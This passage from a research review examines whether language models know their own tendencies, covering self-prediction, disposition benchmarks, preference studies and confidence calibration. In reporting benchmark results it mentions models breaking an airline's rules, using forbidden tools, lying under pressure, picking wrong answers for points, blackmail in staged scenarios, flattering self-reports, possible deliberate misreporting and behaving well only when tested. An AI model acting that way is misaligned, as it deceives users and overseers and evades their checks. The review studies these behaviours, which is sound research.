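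The same benchmark tests whether a model can foresee the result of a long chain of thought. It presents 196 ethical dilemmas on which three other models disagreed, each with two possible actions. In one condition the model reasons at length and then gives a probability for each action. In another it predicts, without reasoning, which probabilities it would end up with. In a third it just gives its immediate answer. The researchers compare these probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

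KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where p stands for the probabilities after reasoning and q for either the prediction or the immediate answer. The result is 0 if the two match, and grows as they move apart. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictions were on average much closer to the result of reasoning than the immediate answers were.

That could mean GPT-5.2 can predict where its reasoning will lead, but a more cautious answer would have the same effect. Suppose the model gives the two actions 60% and 40% after reasoning, and its immediate answer is 95% and 5%. The divergence between the two answers is about 0.56. A model that predicted 50% and 50% for every dilemma would get about 0.02 here, without using any information about its reasoning. Testers could rule this out by adding an even split, or the model's average answer, as a baseline.

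Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models how changes to a prompt would affect them, such as whether a particular edit would alter their final answer. Current models showed some skill at this but made systematic mistakes on simple questions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, improved the overall scores of three families of open models. The improvement transferred somewhat to tasks outside the training, a slightly more encouraging result than in Binder and colleagues' tests. But Zeng and colleagues caution that the gains may not come from privileged access, meaning a way to learn facts about oneself that is unavailable to an outside observer with the same inputs, outputs and resources.

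The advantage over peers may also depend on the property being predicted. In tests reported in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), models from five families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, showed no consistent advantage in predicting whether their own answers were correct over predicting whether each other's were. Correctness depends partly on the question and the facts, so a model can often judge another model's answer without knowing much about that model. The second letter of the animal a model would add to a list depends much more on which model is answering.

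### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suspect that their trained models simulate themselves. Under this hypothesis, the network first computes the answer it would give to the plain question, then extracts the requested property from that answer. For the sentence about Mount Fuji, an earlier layer would compute "Fuji" and a later one "u", and the model would write only the "u".

Several of their results fit this explanation. If the network computes the odds of "cat", "bear" and "bat", it could also get the odds of each second letter right without having seen those odds in training. If further training changes its answers, a simulation that runs on the same network should change too. This would also explain why models do badly on long outputs, since a network that has to reply at once cannot write a whole story internally to find its main character's name.

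However, Binder and colleagues inferred self-simulation from behaviour and did not look for it inside the models. Their results are also consistent with the models computing the property without working out the full answer. Researchers could look for "Fuji" in an open model's activations, replace it with another mountain, and check whether the predicted letter changes to match.

Simulation can also happen outside the network. A model can use Christian and Mazor's tool to query a fresh copy of itself and get back a sample of its actual behaviour. The harder case is a model that simulates its answer silently and reports only a letter.

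### Does a model that reruns itself know itself?

Binder and colleagues posted a summary of their study online under the title *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, and several readers objected in the comments. One suggested that finetuning had merely taught the models to drop the hypothetical. On this account, a model asked for the third letter of the response it would give handles the question as if it were "What is the third letter of the answer to this question?" It then needs only ordinary two-step reasoning, as when a model names the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". The model predicts its own answers better than other models do because it tends to answer a rephrased question the way it answered the original.

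Another reader compared this to fitting the same statistical model to two random halves of a dataset. The two fitted models will probably resemble each other more than either resembles a different type of model, but nobody would call that introspection.

One of the researchers replied that untrained models do badly on these questions, so the task can't be as trivial as rephrasing. Before training, GPT-3.5 predicted its own answers less accurately than Llama predicted them. This shows that a model doesn't automatically predict itself better than other models do, but it doesn't refute the first critic, who expects untrained models to be confused by the hypothetical framing and trained ones to have learned to ignore it.

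*Me, Myself, and π* reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B was finetuned to begin its responses to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. The model could then predict those words, although the training had included no questions about itself. However, the prediction prompt still contained the original question, and the correct prediction was the same word the model had learned to write in response to it. The model could therefore have succeeded just by repeating a learned response. For this reason, Binder and colleagues ask models to predict a property of their response rather than the response itself.

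The researchers' second argument is that even a rerun can teach a model something about itself. In the trolley problem, a person can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Someone who imagines this choice may realise that they would pull the lever, and conclude that consequences matter more to them than they had thought. Similarly, a model that simulates its answer to a business question could find that it favours the more profitable option. The researchers admit that this works only if the answer reflects something specific to the model, as its view on introducing subscription fees might.

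Both sides could agree that the network computes its answer and then a property of that answer. They disagree about whether this counts as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* takes a position in between. It accepts that a model that simulates its own processing has privileged access, but for introspection it also requires a second-order representation, one that is about the model's own state. It compares this to the difference between a program that uses a value in memory and one that can also obtain a description of that value. Computing "Fuji" and then "u" requires only using the value.

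Lindsey similarly concludes that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others because they have access to the abstractions they have learned, but that this doesn't show explicit awareness of their own processing. The self-predictions measured so far would probably also fail Song and colleagues' test, which compares a model with an outsider who uses no more computation. An outsider who can run the model could ask it the question directly and read the second character of its answer, which takes little computation and is more reliable than a self-prediction that is wrong half the time.

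Self-knowledge requires less than introspection if it means accurate information a model has about itself in particular, however it was acquired. A model that correctly predicts its choice on subscription fees, where other models would choose differently, has such information even if it got it by rerunning the prompt. But it has learned only its answer to that prompt, not what caused the answer or how often it would choose the profitable option on other prompts.

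Self-prediction would be more useful for long or dangerous tasks that are difficult to stage than for short questions, which a tester can simply ask the model. But a model can't simulate such a task in the moment before it replies, and Binder and colleagues' models already failed to predict the name of a character in a story.

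## Knowing one's own tendencies across situations

A model that can predict its answer to any single question may still not know how often it gives in to users. To work out that it gives in on 30% of biology questions, it would have to predict its behavior on many of them and count how often it switched its answer. It can't do all that before writing a single number, and simulating one exchange gives it only one outcome. A model knows a disposition if it can correctly state such a rate, or at least tell in which situations the rate is higher.

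To check whether counting is the obstacle, Blandfort and Pawar suggest showing a model all the biology questions at once and asking for the overall rate. If models have trouble combining many outcomes, this should work worse than asking about each question separately and averaging the replies.

A model could also get the rate without simulating anything. A developer might put a record of the model's past behaviour into the context, or the model might have learned the rate as a fact during training. The model might also rely on what it has read about AI systems in general. This can produce a correct answer, but it would not be self-knowledge, because the answer isn't based on anything specific to the model. Studies in this area disagree largely because some rule out this reliance on general knowledge and others don't.

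### Nine behaviours and a noise ceiling

*Strangers to Themselves* covers sycophancy and eight other behaviours. In one test, the model works as an airline's customer service agent while a simulated customer keeps demanding changes that the airline's rules forbid. The researchers count how often the model makes a forbidden change and, as a separate behaviour, how often it hands the customer over to a human. In another test, an agent under growing pressure can finish its task by using a forbidden tool. Other tests measure demographic bias in decisions such as loans, lying under pressure, giving an answer the model believes is wrong in order to earn more points, and blackmail or leaks in staged scenarios. The ninth behaviour is how often the model answers exam questions correctly, which depends on the facts as well as on the model.

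Blandfort and Pawar divided each behaviour into conditions and measured its rate in each one. For sycophancy, a condition was an exam subject. For lying, it was a combination of topic and prompt style. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran the larger ones with and without reasoning and counted each setting as a separate model, for a total of twelve. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, averaged over models and behaviours.

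The measured rates depend partly on chance. If a model's true rate is 30% and the test has 20 questions, the measured rate will usually fall between 20% and 40%. For each model and behaviour, the researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor could expect given this noise. They simulate many pairs of repeated measurements, correlate the two halves of each pair, and take the square root of the average correlation. If repeated measurements correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8. They drop any case in which repeated measurements would correlate at less than 0.5, since the rates would then be mostly noise.

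A model also can't show self-knowledge if it behaves just like every other model. To find out how much there is to know, the researchers average the other models' measured rates and correlate this average with the target model's rates. With r for this correlation and c for the noise ceiling, the model-specific share of the behaviour is

1 − (r/c)².

If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is about 0.44. The share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models do badly on the same subjects, and about 0.10 for choosing wrong answers that earn more points. It was 0.76 for demographic bias and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. A failure to predict oneself therefore means much more in the last two cases than in the first two. The airline figure is uncertain because it rests on only seven conditions per model. The share is also an upper limit, since a model may be unable to report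 some of what sets it apart.

### Taking the model out of the question

The researchers asked each model about its own rates in two ways. In the first, the model received only a description of the situation. In the second, it saw the exact test questions one at a time and predicted its result on each. The researchers averaged these predictions, so the model did not have to estimate the overall rate itself. As a generic-subject control, they asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behavior.

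| What the model receives | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

When the models were given only a description, their self-reports were almost unrelated to their behaviour. Showing them the exact questions helped, but the median result was still only 27% of the noise ceiling. With the same questions shown, answers about AI in general (+0.28) predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its answers about itself (+0.24). Asking about "you" therefore brought no detectable benefit, though the difference is within the range of chance and doesn't show that generic questions work better. The average of the other models' measured behaviour reached +0.53 without asking the target model any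 questions.

The generic question still described the situation with words such as "your answer", so the models might have imagined themselves in it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions without "you" and ran them on the six smaller models. With the exact questions, the correlation was +0.37 when the final question was about the model and +0.38 when it was about AI in general.

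The wording changed what the models wrote. When the question was about "you", 72% of the answers to description-only questions were exactly 0, compared with 49% when the same questions were asked about a different subject. A model asked whether it would give in tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", but when asked about a typical assistant, it may reason that such assistants give a lot of weight to a confident user and predict 100%.

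Models also showed no special knowledge of themselves when given their own track records. A model that saw its measured rates for some conditions as examples scored +0.19 when predicting its rates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not among the models under test, scored +0.28 from the same records. That gap could mean that Claude is better at reading such data, so the researchers had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. The models did about equally well with their own record (+0.24) and with another model's (+0.25).

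### Whose behaviour the answers describe

The +0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because the comparison is somewhat unfair. Averaging over several models cancels out some of their individual errors, while the target model has only its own answers.

Another test avoids this problem by comparing one model's answers with one model's behaviour at a time. Suppose Llama predicts that it gives in more on law than on mathematics. Its predictions should fit its own behaviour better than GPT-5.5's if they come from self-knowledge, but fit both about equally well if they come from a general idea of how AI systems behave. Across all pairs, answers based on the exact questions correlated at +0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of +0.02. Answers about AI in general showed a similar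 self-advantage.

In the data the researchers used to choose their settings, the self-advantage was larger for two behaviours, at +0.21 for using forbidden tools and +0.17 for exam accuracy. In the data they held out for the final test, it was −0.11 and +0.03. Without the held-out data, they might have reported self-knowledge of both behaviours based on results that were probably due to chance.

Blandfort and Pawar found one small result in the other direction. When they controlled for the average behaviour of the other models, self-predictions based on exact questions still correlated at +0.12 with the target's behaviour (95% confidence interval +0.05 to +0.20). Most of this correlation came from demographic bias and sycophancy. It could be a trace of self-knowledge, but it would also appear if a model detected something about the questions that the others had missed.

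The researchers also ran a peer control in which six models predicted each other by name. Given only a description, the models predicted their own exam accuracy about as well as the others' (+0.16 and +0.15), and every other model predicted Llama-3.3-70B better than it predicted itself. Given the exact questions, they predicted themselves much better (+0.41) than the others (+0.21). But their answers about another model matched their own results (+0.28) better than that model's. They seem to have worked through the questions themselves, whichever model they were asked about. This resembles the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues suspect. It provides information about the answering model but doesn't show that the model can tell its own tendencies from another's. The finding comes from the same preliminary data in which the self-advantage looked larger than it later proved to be.

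### A flattering bias

Asking about "you" consistently led models to make more favourable predictions than asking about AI in general. On the six behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves when given only a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact questions. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models given only a description predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so they treat it as descriptive.

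Models' flattering predictions about themselves are sometimes more accurate than their predictions about AI in general. When models had only a description of the test with points for wrong answers, their predictions about themselves were 2 points too low on average, while those about AI in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine behaviours, asking about AI in general with the exact questions shown reduced the average bias from −9 points to −2. But the typical error hardly changed, at 24 points for AI in general and 23 for the model itself. Asking about AI in general therefore helps correct overly favourable self-reports, but it doesn't make the estimates more precise.

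The bias grew when the question described the bad behaviour more explicitly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average rate of 75% when asked in vague terms about the test with points. Its prediction fell to 0% when the description specified that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's prediction fell from 44% to 8%.

Models may know their rates but not admit them, so the researchers tried a technique from surveys on sensitive topics, in which the respondent only says how many items on a list apply. Comparing the answers for lists with and without the bad behaviour gives an estimate of its rate without an open admission. The estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. Llama 4 Maverick did give informative answers about forbidden tools (+0.47) when the question used slang that presented the behaviour as normal for models, but the other models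 did not. A few models may therefore hold back some information, and Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

### Larger models and the study's limits

The larger models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at describing themselves. On the four behaviours that allowed a comparison, their plain self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. With the exact questions, the larger models scored +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32. The larger models' predictions also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted the larger models' own behaviour.

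This null result is weaker than the others because the interval includes a modest improvement. Across all twelve models, those with higher exam accuracy tended to give better plain self-reports (r = 0.48, p ≈ 0.12). A larger set of models might show a clear trend.

Some of the larger models behaved too well for the test to measure their self-knowledge. GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in any of the final test conditions, and like every other model, it predicted that it never would. The prediction was correct, but the researchers had to leave GPT-5.5 out because there was no variation to predict. Its prediction would be poor evidence of self-knowledge in any case, since models that did use the tools made the same one.

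GPT-5.5 may also have noticed that it was being tested. Blandfort and Pawar can't detect this, and a model that behaves well only in tests could have a different rate in real use. On the tests with long tasks, a model saw only the opening situation, so it had to forecast a whole interaction as well as its own tendencies. The researchers wrote down thirteen expectations before the final test. Nine held, including the main result that asking about "you" brings no real advantage. One held in part, and three failed, including the expectation that the self-advantage would be concentrated in two behaviours.

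### Tendencies that researchers have added

The most encouraging evidence comes from models that researchers have given new tendencies. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from *Tell me about yourself* in which Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on examples of behaviour such as risky or cautious choices. The models could then report that they were risk-seeking or risk-averse, although the training examples never described the behaviour and the prompt gave no hint of it.

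Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report such tendencies in detail. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, always chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. A random weight between −100 and +100 determines how much each attribute matters to him. If wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and xᵢ is an option's value on it, the character picks the option with the higher total

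w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and the other attributes are equal. A condo that scores 0.9 on height and 0.2 on area gets 72 − 8 = 64 points, while one that scores 0.3 and 0.8 gets 24 − 32 = −8, so he chooses the first.

The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character, without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then had each model make new choices as these characters and calculated the weights that best explained those new choices. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the calculated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

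The original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, served as the control. When they answered the same questions, their stated weights correlated with the finetuned models' calculated weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. General knowledge helped little because the weights were random. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

This is good evidence that a model can describe a rule it follows across many situations, even if it has only seen examples of the rule, but it doesn't show how the model does this. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the finetuning may have taught the models to describe the weights as a side effect, without introspection. A related possibility is that the models learned "Macbeth likes high ceilings" as a fact about a character, and used it both to choose for him and to answer questions about him. The models' answers would still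 be correct, and they would meet this report's definition of self-knowledge to the extent that they describe how the model itself chooses in that role.

The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to 0.80, the best result they know of for people reporting their own decision weights.

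Plunkett and colleagues also tested the models on 100 new characters whose choices the models had never seen, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Here the models had to use the weights they would naturally give to factors such as price. Their stated weights correlated with their choices at 0.46 and 0.40 before training in reporting, and at 0.71 and 0.70 after it. These results are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than those of the first experiment, because common sense could also produce accurate reports. Another model might well guess that GPT-4o's Jean Valjean cares about the price of cereal. Plunkett and colleagues don't report a comparison with another model's guesses for the new characters.

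### Stated preferences and later choices

Other studies compare stated preferences, which a model expresses when asked, with revealed preferences, which researchers infer from its choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, for example, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model how likely various outcomes are and what it would decide. They then try to work out how bad different results would have to be for its decisions to make sense.

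Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the highest correlations in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute. They showed five unnamed leading models every pair of 72 entities, asked which had the more positive impact on the world, and ranked the entities by how often each was chosen. In separate queries, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in the lottery asked which of two entities to donate to. The ranking from these answers had a correlation with the first of between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model.

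These models clearly give advice in line with their stated preferences. But the two questions are very similar, since a user who wants to donate will usually want to know which entity does more good. The result is close to the agreement between paraphrases that self-consistency tests measure. The models also judged the entities rather than describing themselves, and the researchers treated those judgments as preferences.

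The link between models' preferences and their behaviour weakened as the tasks became less similar to the preference questions. Slama and colleagues found that models refused to give donation advice more often for entities they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. They then told the models that a correct answer to a reading question would win money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear effect. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy for the most and least preferred entities differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers detected no effect on longer tasks with tools, but they note that they ran too few trials to find a small one.

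Preferences can also predict choices without being specific to a model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a separate ranking of outcomes for each of seven models, based on the model's choices, and these rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. But *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that such preferences were similar across models and mostly unsurprising, such as preferring to save more lives. If so, one model's stated preferences might predict another's choices nearly as well. Slama and colleagues don't report testing this, or asking models about AI in general for comparison, so their correlations don't show whether a model knows anything about itself in particular.

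The size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends heavily on the allowed answers. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs. They derived a second ranking from the actions the models chose in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the comparisons, and the researchers discarded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Being forced to choose had apparently made the model state preferences it barely had.

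Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect. Many models chose them so often that too few clear decisions remained, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. So the same model can seem to know its values well or not at all, depending on whether the tester lets it decline to choose. Mahajan and colleagues also showed the models their own stated rankings before the dilemmas, but this did not reliably make their choices match those rankings.

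*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions about their preferences to predict what they would do in the last round of games about money, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. Their accuracy for the partner's earnings and for the environment varied with the game and the model.

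### Questionnaires

Several studies from 2026 give models statements to agree or disagree with, as psychologists do with people. A common objection to this method is that questionnaires written for humans may measure the wrong traits, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* uses 300 items that describe things language models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Five traits emerged from the answers, and each model's scores on them were stable across repetitions.

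The models' self-reports were weak predictors of their behaviour. The models also responded to ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of these responses for the same five traits. On average, the self-reports correlated with these ratings at only 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the raters judged it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

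Even the self-reports disagreed across formats, an inconsistency that repeating the same items 30 times could not have revealed. The questionnaire contained both direct statements and short scenarios with four options, and the models' rankings on the two were unrelated (r = −0.07).

Checking a model's self-reports against another model's ratings can make them look more accurate than they are. For responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by three large language models but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) and may not replicate. A plausible explanation is that the models being rated and the models rating them share an idea of what a good assistant is like. If so, a developer who relied on the model ratings would mistake that shared idea for accurate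 self-reports.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questions more closely to the behaviour. They took 155 statements from psychological questionnaires and reworded each as advice, such as that a person who is upset with someone should try to see the other side. They then wrote scenarios in which a user asks for advice and one of two actions fits the statement. Across 25 models, self-reports still predicted the recommendations poorly. For example, models often agreed that people should think before acting, then recommended the impulsive option.

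Random variation is unlikely to be the main reason the models described their own tendencies badly. Even in scenarios where human opinion was evenly split, a model recommended the same action in over 90% of repeated samples on average. Different models also mostly gave the same advice, so little of the behaviour was specific to any one of them. However, Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to commit to one option, and many would probably have hedged without that instruction.

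Both questionnaire studies measure self-report and behaviour in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that such studies can miss a real link between the two if they ask about broad traits, which predict specific behaviour only weakly even in humans. That is a fair objection to asking a model how cautious it is in general. It applies less to Blandfort and Pawar's study, where models saw the exact questions and a model's answers still predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers did.

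### Why some designs find knowledge and others do not

The positive and negative results are compatible because they concern different kinds of self-knowledge. Betley and colleagues asked models for the direction of a tendency that training had just pushed one way. Plunkett and colleagues asked how much weight models gave to different factors in a kind of choice. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a behaviour occurs in each of many situations, and the 25-model questionnaire tested whether models' descriptions of themselves set them apart from other models. A model could know that it tends to take risks without knowing whether it does so more in medicine or in finance.

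A decision weight may also be easier to report than a rate. A model that chooses by ceiling height uses that preference in every choice, so the preference could be present in its activations each time. A 30% rate of giving in on biology questions only summarizes many separate outcomes. If Blandfort and Pawar are right about where rates are stored, this would explain part of the difference, but none of these studies examined the models' internals to check.

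The source of the tendency also matters. A model can't guess randomly assigned preference weights, such as those for Macbeth's choice of condos, so if it reports them correctly, it must have learned them. When asked about its sycophancy or rule-breaking, a model can draw on the many descriptions of AI assistants in its training data, and it has probably also learned from training how a good assistant should describe itself. An answer based on either may not match its own behaviour.

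Blandfort and Pawar offer a different reason for their results, which is that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first round of training in *Self-Interpretability* didn't reward correct self-reports either. It consisted only of choices, yet the models could then report the weights with a correlation of about 0.5.

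To combine the strengths of both designs, researchers could finetune a model to give in often on a random selection of exam subjects and rarely on the rest, using only examples of the behaviour, and then ask it how often it gives in on each subject. Because the subjects were chosen at random, neither the original model nor a general theory of AI assistants could predict the right pattern. If the finetuned model still gave the same figure for every subject, rates would seem to be harder to report than decision weights. If it reported the pattern correctly, the obstacle in *Strangers to Themselves* would more likely be the ready-made answers that models have learned about AI assistants.

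## Knowing when one's answers are right

When a model answers "water" to the photosynthesis question and adds that it is 90% sure, its output contains a claim about plants and a second claim about its own answer. Blandfort and Pawar compared models' predicted and measured accuracy for whole exam subjects, but a confidence figure has to be more specific because it applies to a single answer.

Researchers use the word "calibration" for at least three properties of such figures:

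- Stated confidence can match correctness. Of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be right. This is calibration in the usual sense.
- Confidence can sort right answers from wrong ones by being higher for the right ones. A clearer name for this is discrimination.
- Stated confidence can match agreement among the model's own samples. A model that says it is 90% sure should then give the same answer in about nine runs out of ten.

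If a model's stated confidence matches how often its sampled answers agree, that is a form of self-consistency, since a tester can check it without knowing the right answers. Calibration in the usual sense is not self-consistency, because checking it requires those answers. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, still lists calibration as an example, though it concedes that the correct answers have to come from outside the model.

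### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it reports 70% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 30 errors because right and wrong answers get the same score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about this case.

Another model also answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, but it assigns 90% confidence to 60 of its answers and 40% to the other 40. It gets 54 of the 60 and 16 of the 40 right, so both confidence levels match its accuracy. It is as well calibrated as the model that always assigns 70%, but far more useful, because a user who checks only the 40 low-confidence answers will find 24 of the 30 errors.

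The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester groups the answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Both models have an ECE of 0. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the model that always says 70% and about 0.79 for the other.

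The Brier score reflects both properties. With cⱼ for the confidence in answer j, and zⱼ equal to 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score is

B = (1/N) Σⱼ (cⱼ − zⱼ)²,

and lower is better. Always saying 70% gives 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The model with two confidence levels gets 0.54 × 0.1² + 0.06 × 0.9² + 0.16 × 0.6² + 0.24 × 0.4² = 0.15.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, use a formula from weather forecasting that splits the score into three parts:

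B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared calibration error, which is 0 for both models. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each confidence group lies from the overall accuracy. It is 0 for the model that always gives 70% confidence and 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06 for the other, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.21 and 0.15.

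Sample agreement can fail on both counts. Suppose a model answers in all ten samples that the oxygen comes from carbon dioxide. A tester who used its 100% agreement as a measure of confidence would be certain of a wrong answer. If the model also stated 100% confidence, that figure would match its samples perfectly and still be misplaced. The table includes a model that repeats the same answer in this way on every question, and another whose stated confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones but is far too low.

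| How a model with 70 right answers out of 100 sets its confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 60 questions (54 right), 40% on 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 20% when right, 10% when wrong | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Sample agreement, which is always 100% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A developer could fix the model that gives 20% and 10% by rescaling its figures, because they are already in the right order. If a model gives the same figure every time, rescaling can correct its calibration but not its discrimination, because right and wrong answers will still get the same figure.

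### Early results: P(True) and P(IK)

Much of the later work builds on an Anthropic study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The study tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, which are now several generations old, and measured their confidence both before and after they answered.

To measure the model's confidence after it had answered, they showed it a question with an answer it had proposed and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, the largest model's P(True) was reasonably calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model several of its other sampled answers to the same question helped further, especially when the answers were short.

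P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, made before it answers a question, of the probability that it will answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict, through an added output, the share that were right. If 20 of the 30 were right, the target was 67%. On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

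P(IK)'s performance on tasks other than trivia shows why one score isn't enough. After training on trivia alone, it was very good at separating arithmetic problems the model could answer from those it couldn't (AUROC 0.928), but its Brier score was a mediocre 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training improved the Brier score to 0.042, while the AUROC rose only to 0.987, so the model had mostly lacked calibration on arithmetic. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the model trained only on trivia gave low probabilities throughout and also separated the two groups poorly (AUROC 0.606).

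P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. When the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they added a Wikipedia article containing the answer, although the training had included only questions without accompanying text.

Kadavath and colleagues distinguish P(True), which concerns whether a proposed answer is true, from P(IK), which concerns whether the model can answer a question. They treat only the second as a fact about the model, because an answer's truth is a fact about the world even when the model wrote the answer. But they add that a model trained on P(IK) may only have learned how hard questions are in general.

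### Reasonable decisions from wrong estimates

A model's confidence matters most when it has to decide whether to attempt something. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. They turned off reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before estimating its chances. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better, although more capable Claude models were.

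The researchers then offered the models programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. If p is the chance of success, a contract is worth 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a model that puts its chances at 80% expects to earn 60 cents per contract. The researchers had chosen the tasks so that the real chance of success was 50%, so a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average.

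Each model accepted contracts when its stated chance of success was above a fairly steady threshold and declined them when it was below. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given these estimates, and that the models did badly mainly because the estimates were too high. A tester who checked only whether decisions followed from stated confidence would have rated the models highly despite their overconfidence.

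The evidence for rationality is less strong than it sounds. The researchers worked out how much each model seemed to value money by assuming that, at its threshold t, it was indifferent between accepting and declining. With u(w) for the value of having w dollars,

t · u(w+1) + (1 − t) · u(w−1) = u(w).

The evidence for the models' rationality is that they kept to their thresholds. The paper also treats the rise of u with wealth as a sign of rationality, but the equation guarantees that rise. It makes each extra dollar worth (1 − t)/t times the previous one, which is positive for any threshold t between 0 and 100%.

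The models also estimated their chances before stating their decision in the same reply, so the estimate may have influenced the decision. Ghosh and colleagues used different prompts for the estimate and the decision and found much less agreement between them, though in far smaller models. In their answer-or-pass test, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so a model should answer whenever it is more than two-thirds sure. Yet models passed in 27% of the cases where they had stated a confidence of 90% or more.

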